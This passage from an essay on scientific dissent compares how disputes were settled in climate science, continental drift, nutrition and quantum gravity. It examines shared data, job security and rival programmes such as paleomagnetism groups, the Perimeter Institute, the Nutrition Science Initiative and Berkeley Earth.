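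The corrections did not end the wider argument. In 2014 McNider and Christy repeated the "one-quarter" claim in the *Wall Street Journal*. RealClimate redid the 1994 calculation with the 2014 version of the record and found underlying warming of 0.15°C per decade, almost exactly what Hansen's group had expected. The uncertainty on a trend over so few years is about as large as the trend, so this agreement proves little, but the new figure removes the basis for the original claim. Christy and Spencer still hold that models warm too much, and in 2025 they helped write a US government report that made the same argument. They have a point about the air high above the tropics, where the IPCC's 2021 report accepted that models overestimate the warming.

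### Lindzen and Hansen on how much warming to expect

Richard Lindzen held an endowed chair at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, so his career was very secure. He was also a lead author of the chapter on climate processes and feedbacks in the IPCC's 2001 report. He agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet but expected much less warming than most of his colleagues did.

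The disagreement is over one quantity, the combined strength of climate feedbacks (*f*). Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C. That warming changes water vapour, ice and clouds, which in turn add to it or subtract from it. The total warming in °C is 1.2 / (1 − *f*), so an *f* of 0.6 gives 3°C, close to the usual estimate.

In 2001 Lindzen, Ming-Dah Chou and Arthur Hou proposed a feedback that most models lacked. They had found that high, thin clouds covered less of the tropical Pacific when the sea beneath the clouds was warmer, and they suggested that the gaps let more heat escape to space, much as the iris of an eye opens and closes. They estimated the strength of this feedback at about −1.1. Adding that to 0.6 gives −0.5, which lowers the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to 0.8°C.

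Critics published replies within about a year. Dennis Hartmann and Marc Michelsen reexamined the cloud observations and argued that the pattern came from clouds far from the tropical storms that were supposed to cause it. A NASA group led by Bing Lin used a newer satellite instrument to measure how much heat such clouds trap and how much sunlight they reflect, and found a small effect in the opposite direction. The idea survived in a weaker form. In 2015 Thorsten Mauritsen and Bjorn Stevens added an iris effect to a climate model and found that it moderately reduced the warming. By 2021 the IPCC allowed for a small cooling effect from shrinking tropical cloud, though other cloud changes outweigh it. Lindzen was probably wrong about the size of the effect, but his dissent was productive because it led his colleagues to measure something they had mostly ignored.

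Hansen thinks the consensus errs in the other direction. He directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies from 1981 to 2013, and in a 2007 essay he accused his colleagues of understating the danger of rising seas because caution is professionally safe. In 2015 he and his co-authors posted a paper in a journal with public peer review, arguing that meltwater from the ice sheets could disrupt ocean currents and that the sea might rise by several metres within 50 to 150 years. Some reviewers and other readers objected that the rapid melting was an input to the model rather than a result. The paper's title called 2°C of warming "highly dangerous" in the first version, but said it "could be dangerous" in the final version, published in 2016.

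In 2023 Hansen and colleagues estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually bring 4.8°C of warming, give or take 1.2°C. This is above the IPCC's likely range but inside its wider one of 2 to 5°C. They rely heavily on evidence that the last ice age was colder than earlier estimates suggested, and they think that haze from burning fuel has hidden more of the warming than the IPCC estimates. If so, warming should have sped up after 2020, when new rules removed most of the sulphur from ship fuel. 2023 and 2024 were exceptionally hot, but climate scientists disagree about how much of that heat was due to cleaner ship fuel, and Michael Mann, among others, thinks the existing models account for the observed warming well enough. Critics could not test Hansen's claim about ice sheets collapsing over the next century as quickly as they could test Lindzen's proposal about clouds, which form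 every day.

### Continental drift before 1950

Alfred Wegener's opponents could do little to his career because he did not work for geologists. According to Hoffman's *The Tooth of Time* (2012), he taught meteorology and astronomy at Marburg, on temporary funding for the first seven years, and had been reading geology seriously for about four months when he presented his theory in 1912. He later held a chair of meteorology and geophysics at Graz in Austria.

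Wegener's distance from geology hurt his work. He at first believed that continental rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300 degrees higher than the material beneath it, which would have left solid continents floating on soft material. Later laboratory work pointed the other way, and Hoffman notes that Wegener had dropped the claim by the third edition of his book. But it is doubtful that geologists rejected his theory because he was an outsider. *Plate tectonics* points out that his work in meteorology and geophysics was well known and that *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary. Geologists who took up his theory fared no better in the United States.

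One of them, the Harvard professor Reginald Daly, suggested that the layer under the crust is glassy, so that it flows slowly under steady pressure, and that continents break at their edges and slide downhill over it. Oreskes records that he urged his American colleagues to take up the question and that few did. Another was Alexander du Toit, a South African who had a secure income, for most of his career as a government geologist and then as a consultant to the De Beers diamond company. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for him to travel to South America in 1923 and compare its rocks with South Africa's, and in 1927 it published the many similarities he had found.

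Oreskes says geologists on both sides of the Atlantic had a lively debate about what moved the continents, and she rejects the once-standard textbook explanation that nobody could say. The most important contribution came from Arthur Holmes, the head of geology at Durham, who had made his name by using radioactivity to date rocks. He based his argument for convection on heat. He assumed that the layer under the crust held only 1/700 as much radioactivity as basalt, which he thought was too low, but even then the layer would produce about 24 times as much heat each year as all the world's volcanoes release. For 200 million years of that heat to escape through the oceans, about a third of the sea floor would have to sink and melt while new floor formed elsewhere. Currents strong enough to do this would carry continents along at around 5 centimetres a year.

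Krill (2009), in *Not Getting the Drift*, a self-published history, claims that an American editor turned down an article on this. In 1927 Holmes offered to write one for Charles Schuchert, a Yale palaeontologist and an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, if Schuchert thought it "not too speculative". Schuchert showed the letter to his colleague Chester Longwell and replied, "I will not ask you to write the paper". Krill cites Oreskes's 1999 book for both letters, though her shorter account of the controversy omits the exchange. Lewis, in *Arthur Holmes’ Scientific Legacy*, quotes a letter of December 1927 in which Holmes told Schuchert that he was trying to develop the idea of convection currents, but does not mention a refusal.

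The dates also fit poorly with Krill's account, in which Holmes took his paper to Scotland after Schuchert turned it down. The Geological Society of Glasgow dates his lecture there to 12 January 1928, and Lewis dates the letter she quotes only two weeks earlier. If that letter contained the offer, a reply could hardly have crossed the Atlantic before the lecture, but there may have been two letters. Even if Krill has the order right, the words he quotes show an editor declining to commission an article, which is less serious than rejecting a finished one. Holmes wasn't silenced either. He published in Glasgow in 1931, lectured in the United States and published a related paper in a Washington journal in 1933. In 1944 he included a chapter on drift in a textbook, against much advice, and the publisher reprinted the book eighteen times in twenty years.

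Historians have often treated a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York as the moment when Americans turned against drift. Robert Newman argues in *American Intransigence* (2007) that Americans had been discussing the theory well before then, and that the meeting mattered far less than a 1928 book that only purported to contain the papers read there. In his view, the final blow came in 1932, when Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford published coordinated articles against drift.

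To explain how the same fossils could lie on both sides of an ocean if the continents had never moved, Schuchert and Willis proposed land bridges that had since sunk. Krill (2011), in *The Chicanery of the Isthmian Links Model*, shows that they disagreed about the kind of bridge. Schuchert wanted wide bridges of continental rock, while Willis held that such rock is too light to sink and that the bridges must have been narrow strips of ocean floor. They published separately but distributed the two articles under one cover. Neither article mentioned the North Atlantic, where freshwater fish had apparently crossed between the continents. A narrow strip would have had no rivers for the fish to swim in. Krill thinks they left out the North Atlantic on purpose. That is plausible but not proven by the omission, since Schuchert's article was about the southern continents. Many geologists accepted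 the bridges although, as Oreskes observes, the only evidence for them was the fossils they had been invented to explain.

Oreskes gives three reasons why Americans were so hostile to drift, each rooted in a habit that had served them well. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses before favouring one, and Wegener seemed to have started with his answer. They had mapped gravity across the United States very successfully by assuming that the crust balances through differences in density, whereas drift would have compressed the crust and made its thickness vary. They also inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that the present is a guide to the past, which is risky if continents keep moving.

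By the 1940s the two sides were arguing over the same evidence in the same journal. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson compared Triassic reptiles from South America and South Africa and found that the two regions shared 43% of families, 8% of genera and no species. He thought this was too little overlap for any direct land connection. Du Toit replied that collectors had barely begun work. Longwell, to whom Schuchert had shown Holmes's letter, turned to a more direct test in *Some Thoughts on the Evidence for Continental Drift* (1944), asking whether measurements showed that continents were still moving. Du Toit relied on measurements that put Greenland's westward movement at up to 36 metres a year. Longwell compared two results from better-equipped observatories. One had Washington moving away from Paris by 4.35 metres in 13 years, and the other had it moving towards Greenwich by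 more than 9 metres over about the same period. They could not both be right, so the errors had to be at least several metres.

Longwell was correct about the measurements. The Atlantic widens by a few centimetres a year, so it had widened by well under a metre over the 13 years, too little for any observatory of the time to detect. Wegener had expected about 2 metres a year because he thought Greenland had broken away from Europe very recently. Longwell also conceded that traces of ancient ice sheets in warm southern countries were the best argument for drift, and he called for experts to examine the rest of the evidence. He asked for incontrovertible evidence before anyone taught drift as fact, which was reasonable, but the theory of sunken land bridges could not have met that standard either. Most American geologists kept rejecting drift until British physicists began to measure the magnetism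 of old rocks in the 1950s.

### Ahrens and the missing diet trial

Edward Ahrens helped to establish half of the case against saturated fat but thought the other half was unproven. At the Rockefeller University in New York, he fed hospital patients liquid diets in which he could swap one fat for another without changing anything else. His experiments in the 1950s helped to show that vegetable oils lower cholesterol in the blood. He did not think this proved that people who changed their diet would have fewer heart attacks, and he wanted a trial before anyone advised the whole country to do so. He ran a well-funded laboratory, and his colleagues could not easily dismiss him as ignorant of the subject.

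In the late 1960s the federal heart institute put him in charge of a panel on whether such a trial was feasible. The trial would need many participants. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of middle-aged men have a heart attack within five years and that a new diet would cut this to 4%. Researchers would need about 13,500 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the men followed the diet so loosely that they got only half the benefit, researchers would need about 57,000. In 1971 another panel advised against a full trial, largely because of its cost, and the institute paid for cheaper studies.

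One of these tested a cholesterol-lowering drug on 3,806 men with very high cholesterol. Its results, published in 1984, showed 19% fewer heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. A government consensus conference that year advised nearly all Americans to eat less fat. Ahrens protested in *The Lancet* in 1985 that a drug trial in high-risk men did not settle what a diet would do or what everyone else should eat. Later drug trials vindicated the majority on cholesterol but did not answer his objection. The results of the trial closest to the one he wanted, which followed nearly 49,000 American women for about eight years, were published in 2006. The women told to eat less fat had no significant reduction in heart disease, but they had cut their saturated fat only a little, so both sides could explain the result.

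A similar objection came from inside the scientific establishment in 1980, just after the federal government advised Americans to avoid too much fat and cholesterol. The Food and Nutrition Board, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, responded with a short report, *Toward Healthful Diets*. The board found no good reason to set cholesterol limits for healthy people and recommended that they keep to a normal weight. It noted that trials of altered diets had produced mixed results and had not shown that the diets lengthened life.

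Critics mostly responded by questioning the board's financial ties. Reporters found that its chairman, Alfred Harper, and another member had worked as consultants for food companies, and a congressional committee held hearings. These questions were fair, but they did not address the board's reading of the trials. In 1989 a different Academy committee recommended limits on fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, so the dissent did not last long even in the institution that published it. The federal guidelines issued in 2015 returned to part of the board's position by dropping the numerical limit on cholesterol in food, but they kept the one on saturated fat.

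### The landscape of possible universes

Leading string theorists disagree with one another. The theory needs six or seven extra dimensions, curled up too small to see, and their shape helps determine which particles and forces exist. String theorists once hoped that only one shape would work. In 2000 Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski pointed out how many choices there are. If a shape has 500 settings and each can take ten values, there are 10^500 combinations, which became the usual figure. In 2003 Shamit Kachru and three colleagues described how to build examples in which empty space has a small positive energy, as it seems to in our universe. Leonard Susskind of Stanford called the whole collection the landscape and urged physicists to stop looking for a unique answer.

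Susskind's argument starts from the energy of empty space, which is roughly 10^120 times smaller than a simple estimate suggests, for reasons physicists can't otherwise explain. If the possible values were spread evenly over 10^500 kinds of universe, about 10^380 of them would have an energy as low as ours. Galaxies could not form where the energy was much higher, so any observers would be in one of the rare universes where it was low enough. Steven Weinberg had used this reasoning in 1987 to argue that the energy might be small but not zero, and in 1998 astronomers found evidence that he was right.

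David Gross, a Nobel laureate who directed a leading institute for theoretical physics in Santa Barbara, thought this was giving up too early. Physicists have often explained numbers that once looked accidental, but they might stop trying if they can always say that other universes have other values. Tom Banks, another prominent string theorist, doubted that the calculations behind the landscape were sound. All these men had permanent posts and more prestige than most of their critics, so they risked little by disagreeing.

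The quarrel became more technical in 2018, when Cumrun Vafa of Harvard and colleagues conjectured that string theory forbids universes in which empty space has a constant positive energy. The energy would have to keep changing, at a rate above some minimum. Within weeks other theorists pointed out that the known behaviour of the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, appeared to break the rule, and before the end of the year Vafa and others had published a weaker version. Kachru and others defended their constructions of universes with constant positive energy, and specialists still have not settled whether these work. But the conjecture gave astronomers a change in energy to look for. In 2024 and 2025 a galaxy survey using a telescope in Arizona found hints of such a change, too weak to count as a discovery. Confirmation would count against a constant energy, but it would not show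 that string theory is right.

### When shared data settle an argument

Arguing inside the field worked fastest where critics and defenders analysed the same data. Christy and Spencer corrected their sign error in the year Mears and Wentz reported it, and researchers tested Lindzen's iris hypothesis within about a year. A dissenter's criticism can also bring a quick correction. In 2007 Stephen McIntyre, one of the critics of the hockey stick, noticed a jump in the US temperatures published by Hansen's institute. The institute corrected it within days, which lowered recent US figures by about 0.15°C and barely changed the global average. By contrast, nearly forty years passed between Holmes's lecture and the general acceptance of moving continents.

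But du Toit and Longwell had the same longitudes, and Simpson's critics had his list of reptiles. The measurements were too poor to settle the matter. The false cooling in the satellite record was large compared with the trend in dispute, whereas the errors in the longitudes were more than ten times the movement that geologists were looking for. Sharing bad data mainly helps people agree that it is bad. That agreement is useful, and Longwell provided it, but geologists still had to wait for better instruments.

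String theorists share all their equations and still cannot settle the landscape quarrel, though they can quickly settle narrow points, such as whether a proposed rule conflicts with the Higgs field. The satellite corrections also concerned narrow points, since scientists can recognize an error in the height of an orbit whatever they believe about carbon dioxide. Christy and Spencer accepted both corrections but kept their opinion of climate models. It would therefore be wrong to expect opponents who share data to come to agree about the larger question.

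Nutrition scientists had a different problem, because investigators who finished a large trial in Minnesota in 1973 did not publish their main results until 1989. The trial had replaced saturated fat with corn oil in the meals of more than 9,000 people in mental hospitals and a nursing home. In 2016 Christopher Ramsden and colleagues recovered more of the data and reported that cholesterol had fallen without any reduction in deaths. Defenders of the standard advice answered that most patients had stayed on the diet for less than a year. This sensible exchange about shared evidence could have taken place in the 1970s, when Ahrens was asking for exactly this kind of trial.

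A dissenter's false claim is also likely to be checked thoroughly sooner than one that suits the majority, even when the evidence for both is equally open, because the majority has a reason to look for mistakes in it. A satellite record that showed no warming cast doubt on the conclusions of most climate scientists, so capable people examined it closely. The idea of sunken land bridges suited most American geologists, and hardly anyone with influence among them looked for faults in it.

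Job security explains much less of the difference between these outcomes. Daly at Harvard had as secure a job as Lindzen at MIT, and Ahrens's was as secure as Gross's. But this comparison includes only dissenters who left a record. A young geologist in 1930 who privately agreed with Daly but needed a reference from Schuchert had good reason to avoid the subject in print.

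## Founding a rival programme

That young geologist needed an employer who did not care what Schuchert thought. A rival programme can be that employer because it has its own money and posts. Wu and O'Connor advise funders to put some money into less popular approaches, which mostly means paying for programmes of this kind.

Researchers in a rival programme can get a result that embarrasses its founders, and they publish it if they do. This distinguishes the programme from a lobby, which can also have money, staff and reports full of graphs. The American Enterprise Institute's cash offer to climate scientists fails this test because it specified the answer. A funder's politics are a less reliable guide, since a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who has paid for a good deal of opposition to climate policy, helped to fund a study that confirmed global warming.

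| Programme | Founders | Main funders | Size | Test attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetism of old rocks (from 1951) | Patrick Blackett, Keith Runcorn, Edward Irving | Universities and public research money in Britain and Australia | A few university groups | Do ancient compass directions from different continents agree? | No, so the continents have moved |
| Loop quantum gravity (from 1986) | Abhay Ashtekar, Carlo Rovelli, Lee Smolin | Universities, later also private donors | A few dozen groups | Does the speed of light depend on its energy, as some versions suggested? | No sign of it, but the theory does not firmly require it |
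| Berkeley Earth (2010) | Richard and Elizabeth Muller | Private foundations and a US national laboratory | About a dozen people | Do bad thermometers, growing cities or selective data explain the warming? | No |
| Nutrition Science Initiative (2012) | Gary Taubes, Peter Attia | Laura and John Arnold | A small office that paid outside laboratories | Do people lose more fat if they cut carbohydrate but not calories? | Not in its first study |

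### The magnetism of old rocks

The geological programme grew out of a failed theory of magnetism. In 1947 Blackett, a physicist at Manchester, proposed that every large rotating body is magnetic because it rotates. To test this, he built an extremely sensitive magnetometer, an instrument for measuring magnetic fields, but he found no such effect. *Testing Continental Drift* (2013), a history by Irving and another participant, recounts that in 1951 Irving showed how well the instrument could measure the faint magnetism of rocks. Irving was a recent geology graduate whom Runcorn, a former student of Blackett's, had hired at Cambridge. He told Nate Burgess, in *Down to Earth With*, that he owed the job to luck. Runcorn had been complaining over drinks that he could not find a geologist, and a rugby friend gave him Irving's name.

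The measurements show movement in four steps:

1. Lava contains iron minerals that line up with the earth's magnetic field as the lava cools. Grains that settle under water can do the same. Some rocks keep this direction for hundreds of millions of years.
2. A compass needle that is free to tilt lies flat at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. Jan Hospers, a Dutch student at Cambridge, used Icelandic lavas to show that over thousands of years the field averages out to that of a bar magnet along the earth's axis. The tilt of a rock's magnetism therefore gives the latitude at which the rock formed, by the formula tan(tilt) = 2 × tan(latitude).
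3. The rock's magnetism also points towards the ancient pole, and the latitude gives the distance to it. Rocks of different ages from one continent thus give a series of pole positions, which geophysicists call a polar wander path.
4. A single path cannot show whether the pole moved or the continent did. But the earth has only one north pole at a time. If the continents had stayed where they are, all of them would give the same path.

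A hypothetical lava now lies at 20° north, and its magnetism points north and tilts upwards by 49°. The tangent of 49° is 1.15, and half of that is the tangent of 30°. Because the tilt is upwards, the lava formed in the southern hemisphere, at 30° south. It has since moved through 50 degrees of latitude, or about 5,500 km.

Irving tested continental drift on India because, on Wegener's theory, it had crossed more latitudes than any other landmass. The Indian geological survey sent him lava from seven places. He found that India had moved 6,000 km north and turned more than 30 degrees anticlockwise (Davis, 2005, *Biography of Edward Irving*). In 1954 Ken Creer, another Cambridge student, used nine pole positions to plot the first path of the pole relative to Britain. It began in Arizona, crossed the Pacific to eastern Asia and ended at the present pole. To test drift with such paths, someone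 now had to plot one for another continent and compare the two.

Irving went to Australia that year to get one. Cambridge refused him a doctorate for his thesis on Scottish sandstone. He thought the examiners did not know the subject well enough to see what was new in it, though he admitted that his bibliography was short and, according to the Geological Society's *Edward Irving 1927 2014*, later called the thesis skimpy. The refusal hardly mattered, because John Jaeger, an applied mathematician building up geophysics at the Australian National University in Canberra, told Irving over a beer about some disappointments of his own and let him get on with the work.

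Irving and his student Ron Green soon had a path for Australia, and it differed greatly from the British and North American ones. According to the Australian Society of Exploration Geophysicists (ASEG), Tasmania, for example, was very close to the South Pole in the Jurassic. The difference between the paths convinced many geophysicists, including Edward Bullard, one of the most influential in Britain. Irving also compared his latitudes with evidence of ancient climates. Australia has glacial deposits from the Permian, and the magnetism of its rocks put it at high latitudes then.

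Runcorn was slower to accept drift. He first thought the poles had wandered while the continents stayed put, and Frankel, in *The Continental Drift Controversy*, dates his change of mind to 1955–56. He left Cambridge at about the same time. In Doel's *Interview of S. K. Runcorn* (1993), he explains that he wanted his own staff and that the head of his department would not devote all of it to the earth's magnetism. He got the chair of physics at Newcastle after two others had turned it down. Physicists or mathematicians now ran all three main groups, at Newcastle, in Canberra and at Imperial College London, where Blackett had moved. Geologists who disliked drift had little power over their careers.

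Founding a rival programme took more than an instrument and a salary. John Graham, at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, had both before Irving did, and in 1949 he suggested that rock magnetism might show whether continents had drifted. He also invented a good test of whether a rock's magnetism is original. If the magnetic directions in a folded layer agree only after one unfolds the layer on paper, the magnetism is older than the fold. But Kent, in *Forward*, his preface to Frankel's history, says Graham was unable or unwilling to oppose the prevailing American view. Graham explained awkward directions by strain in the rock, or by supposing that the rock had reversed its own magnetism. Japanese researchers had found a rock that does this, but such rocks turned out to be extremely rare.

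Some of the early doubts were reasonable. In *The Zebra Pattern*, Morley recalls sawing about 300 cubes of rock in Ontario and finding that he could change the direction of their magnetism by as much as 90 degrees by banging them on a table. Graham later showed him how to use an alternating magnetic field that slowly dies away to remove the weak magnetism a rock has picked up since it formed and leave the original. Even so, Morley says, the paths agreed well with drift for younger rocks but became confusing for older ones.

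By 1959, Kent writes, every major specialist in the small discipline of rock magnetism favoured moving continents except Graham and two other Americans, Allan Cox and Richard Doell. But most American geologists still rejected the theory, and Kent calls its supporters "a beleaguered group". In 1960 Cox and Doell published a long review that reserved judgement. Cox was cautious because he had measured lavas in Oregon that put the ancient magnetic pole about where India's lavas put it, assuming both places had always been where they are now. This suggested that the Earth's magnetic field had shifted and India need not have moved. The match was a coincidence, because that piece of Oregon had rotated on its own.

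### Stripes on the sea floor

Evidence from the ocean changed their minds. In August 1961 Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason published a magnetic map of the north-eastern Pacific, on which stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism ran for 1,000 km or more. They admitted that they could not explain the stripes, which did not match hills and valleys on the sea bed. Gravity surveys found no buried sheets of rock. Two Americans, Harry Hess and Robert Dietz, had proposed that new sea floor wells up at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Morley, who ran magnetic surveys for the Geological Survey of Canada, came across Dietz's article in December 1962 and saw that it explained the map.

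Each reversal of the earth's field would start a new stripe at the ridge, so Morley could estimate the speed of the sea floor from the width of the stripes. Icelandic lavas suggested a reversal about every half million years, so a pair of stripes, one for each direction of the field, should take about a million years to form. The pairs on the map averaged 35 kilometres across, which meant the sea floor was moving at about 3.5 centimetres a year, not far from the 5 centimetres that Holmes had calculated from heat 35 years earlier.

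Morley sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963 and was told two months later that there was no room for it. He then sent it to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which kept it until late August before rejecting it. The anonymous referee found the idea interesting but better suited to a conversation over martinis. Morley (1986), in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting of the Ocean Floor*, recalls the referee mentioning a cocktail party instead. *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, says both journals thought the idea too speculative, which does not quite match Morley's memory of *Nature*'s reply. On 7 September *Nature* published a paper by Vine and Matthews giving the same explanation, and Morley gave up trying to publish his.

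Morley might have done better inside a rival programme. Vine and Matthews worked in the Cambridge department where Runcorn and Irving had measured their rocks, and they had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean, whereas Morley was reinterpreting other people's data. He had also presented the idea to about 40 geologists and geophysicists in Quebec that June, and nobody asked a question. Morley suspected that none of them had read about both sea-floor spreading and rock magnetism. But Vine told him years later that most readers had not liked the Cambridge paper at first either. Morley lost most of the credit because of the refusals, but they did little harm to geology, since the idea was in print within seven months of his first attempt.

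Two further pieces of work made the idea testable. Cox, Doell and their colleagues in California, and a group in Canberra, dated lavas on land to find out when the Earth's magnetic field had reversed. In 1966 researchers at Columbia University's Lamont observatory published magnetic measurements taken across a ridge in the South Pacific. The stripes on one side were almost a mirror image of those on the other, and their widths matched the dates from land. Malinverno, in a memorial to Walter Pitman, one of the Lamont researchers, compares the process to a tape recorder. Sunken land bridges could not explain this pattern. In 1967–68, as Oreskes recounts, Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker in California and Jason Morgan at Princeton showed that the movements matched those of rigid plates turning on a sphere, which gave the theory its modern form.

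So two of the leading sceptics supplied some of the decisive evidence. According to Kent, their interest in reversals came partly from the peculiar Japanese rock. Kent thinks the ten years of measurements on land nevertheless helped prepare geologists for plate tectonics. That seems fair, because the stripes mean little to anyone who doubts that the earth's field reverses, and Hospers had made the case for reversals while measuring lavas for Runcorn's group.

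### Loop quantum gravity and the Perimeter Institute

Physicists who doubt string theory have had an alternative for about forty years, but no measurement like the one from the South Pacific. In 1986 Abhay Ashtekar rewrote Einstein's equations for gravity in a form closer to those of particle physics. Carlo Rovelli, Lee Smolin and others used the new form to apply quantum rules directly to space, an approach called loop quantum gravity. String theorists usually begin with strings moving through a space that already exists. Loop quantum gravity has no such background, and treats space itself as a network of tiny linked pieces. Rovelli and Smolin calculated in 1995 that areas can grow only in steps, the smallest about 10^-69 square metres. Nobody has yet shown to general satisfaction that such a network looks smooth and obeys Einstein's equations at everyday scales.

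No instrument can detect steps of that size, but for a while an indirect test seemed possible. In some versions of the theory, light of very high energy travels at a slightly different speed from ordinary light, and over billions of years the difference would add up. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had been travelling for about seven billion years. If the effect had its most natural strength, the most energetic particle of light should have arrived about a second late. It arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began. In 2024 Chinese researchers used a brighter burst to tighten the limit on the effect about tenfold. Supporters of loop quantum gravity correctly reply that the theory never firmly predicted the effect, but this means they still have no experiment that could prove them wrong.

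Mike Lazaridis, who made his fortune from the BlackBerry phone, was an unusual benefactor of the programme. He founded the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Canada, in 1999 with 100 million Canadian dollars of his own, and the Canadian and Ontario governments later added large sums. Smolin was one of its first researchers. The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the smaller Foundational Questions Institute in 2005, with about $6 million in initial money from the John Templeton Foundation. It gives modest grants for questions that government agencies tend to consider too speculative.

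Neither institute is a rival programme in the strict sense. Perimeter has always employed string theorists too, and one of them has been its director. Johnston reports in *Perimeter Institute welcome speech reignites the string wars* that another director, Neil Turok, told new students in 2013 that nature had turned out to be simpler than both string theory and loop quantum gravity. This mix of views probably makes Perimeter more useful, because researchers who disagree eat lunch in the same building and students can hear about both approaches before choosing one.

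Smolin set out the general case for rival programmes in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics*. No approach to quantum gravity has experimental support, so he thinks it is a mistake to give most of the posts to people working on one of them. He wants universities and funders to support several approaches until the evidence favours one, and to hire some people for their independence rather than their skill in a popular technique. His argument resembles Solomon's, but it applies even if the rival theories have no separate successes.

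The physicist Sean Carroll replied in a review that shares the book's title, *The Trouble With Physics*. He agreed that physics should support a variety of approaches but thought that string theory owed its dominance to its results. String theorists apply for grants to officials at two government agencies, most of whom work on something else, and need the rest of the physics department and the university to approve their appointments. Carroll concluded that string theorists had persuaded all these people by finding interesting things, and that researchers on loop quantum gravity, whom he considered honest and serious, mostly had not. He also pointed out that loop quantum gravity makes no more testable predictions than string theory.

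Black holes are an example of what he had in mind. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many hidden arrangements it could have, is a quarter of its surface area in natural units. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the arrangements for certain idealised black holes and got exactly a quarter. Loop quantum gravity also gives an entropy proportional to the area, and does so for more realistic black holes, but in the standard calculation researchers get the quarter only by choosing the value of an adjustable number. Most specialists found the string result more impressive.

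Supporters of Smolin can answer that a theory with more people working on it will produce more results. Carroll's best example, though, is Green and Schwarz, whom he praised for pursuing string theory through the 1970s, when hardly anyone else did, until they had a result that changed other physicists' minds. Two people were enough, which makes it harder to argue that loop quantum gravity has too few researchers to produce results. But Smolin's point is that such researchers need jobs, as Green and Schwarz did during those years. Students also don't always choose a theory on its merits. One reader, about to begin a doctorate in Munich, commented under the review that nobody at his university could have told him about anything but string theory.

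Nobody keeps a proper census of quantum gravity researchers. A few dozen groups around the world work on loop quantum gravity. String theorists probably outnumber loop researchers many times over, but so many have taken the mathematics into other subjects that it is hard to say who still counts as a string theorist. Recent evidence on opinion is also thin. In 2025 Alice Chen, Phil Halper and Niayesh Afshordi published a survey of people at a conference on black holes in Copenhagen, of whom 85 out of 151 replied. String theory was the most popular approach to quantum gravity, but fewer than half chose it. The attendees were not a random sample of physicists, but the result suggests that the share of physicists who believe in string theory may be smaller than its share of posts.

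### The Nutrition Science Initiative

Taubes, a journalist, became well known for blaming obesity on carbohydrates rather than fat. In 2012 he and Attia, a physician, founded the Nutrition Science Initiative in San Diego to pay for better experiments. Laura and John Arnold, a couple whose fortune came from energy trading, pledged about $40 million through their foundation.

The hypothesis is that carbohydrates raise insulin, a hormone that makes fat cells store fat. People who eat fewer carbohydrates should then burn more energy and lose more fat, even if they eat the same number of calories. In a 2017 debate in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Taubes blamed sugar in particular. Half of table sugar is fructose, which the liver can turn into fat. He argued that this fat makes the body less responsive to insulin and so leads to diabetes, though he called this explanation speculative. Stephan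 Guyenet, an obesity researcher, objected that obesity had kept rising even though Americans had been eating less sugar since 1999.

Taubes and Attia bravely chose Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health, who thought the hypothesis was probably wrong, to lead their first big study. Seventeen overweight or obese men spent eight weeks in metabolic wards, where staff controlled everything they ate. For the first four weeks, half their calories came from carbohydrate. For the next four, 5% came from carbohydrate and 80% from fat, while total calories and protein stayed the same. The men spent two days a week in sealed rooms, where researchers analysed the air they breathed to measure how much energy they used.

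Hall and colleagues published the results in 2016. Insulin production fell by almost half on the low-carbohydrate diet, as everyone had expected. The men burned 57 more calories a day on that diet when measured in the sealed rooms, an increase of about 2%, and the difference shrank over the following weeks. They did not lose fat any faster. They lost about half a kilogram of fat in the last 15 days of the first diet and took all 28 days of the second to lose another half kilogram. Hall concluded that the hypothesis had failed an important test.

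David Ludwig of Harvard, a leading supporter of the hypothesis, disagreed. All the men had eaten the two diets in the same order, and they had been losing weight from the start because the researchers had slightly underestimated how much food they needed. People use less energy as they lose weight, which could have hidden part of the benefit. A second method, which tracks labelled water through the body and also covers days outside the sealed rooms, gave an increase of 151 calories a day. A kilogram of body fat stores roughly 9,400 calories, so if nothing offset the extra energy use, 57 calories a day would amount to about 2 kg of fat in a year and 151 to about 6 kg. Hall answered that the second method is less reliable after such a large change in diet, and that neither figure explains why fat loss slowed.

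The study was a pilot, but no larger one followed. Relations between the founders and the scientists soured, Attia left, and the Arnolds stopped paying. By 2018 little remained of the organisation beyond a couple of part-time employees and Taubes, who was unpaid. Two other trials it had helped to fund came out that year. In a Stanford trial of 609 adults, those on a healthy low-fat diet lost an average of 5.3 kg in a year and those on a healthy low-carbohydrate diet lost 6.0 kg, too small a difference to mean much. In a Boston trial that Ludwig helped to lead, people who had already lost weight burned about 200 more calories a day on a low-carbohydrate diet, though Hall disputed the analysis. The biochemist Terence Kealey had praised Taubes in Cato Unbound's *Putting Nutrition Claims to the Test* for submitting his own belief to a fair test. Taubes deserves that credit, but he did not treat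 the answer as final, and wrote in the same debate that definitive answers might take another 20 years of research.

### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that the planet might be warming but doubted that anyone had measured it properly. Many weather stations stood in growing cities, which are warmer than the countryside. Volunteers had photographed American thermometers beside car parks and air-conditioning outlets. The established groups used only some of the available stations and adjusted the readings in ways that critics distrusted. In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to redo the work from the beginning. About $150,000 of its first $620,000 or so in funding came from the Koch foundation.

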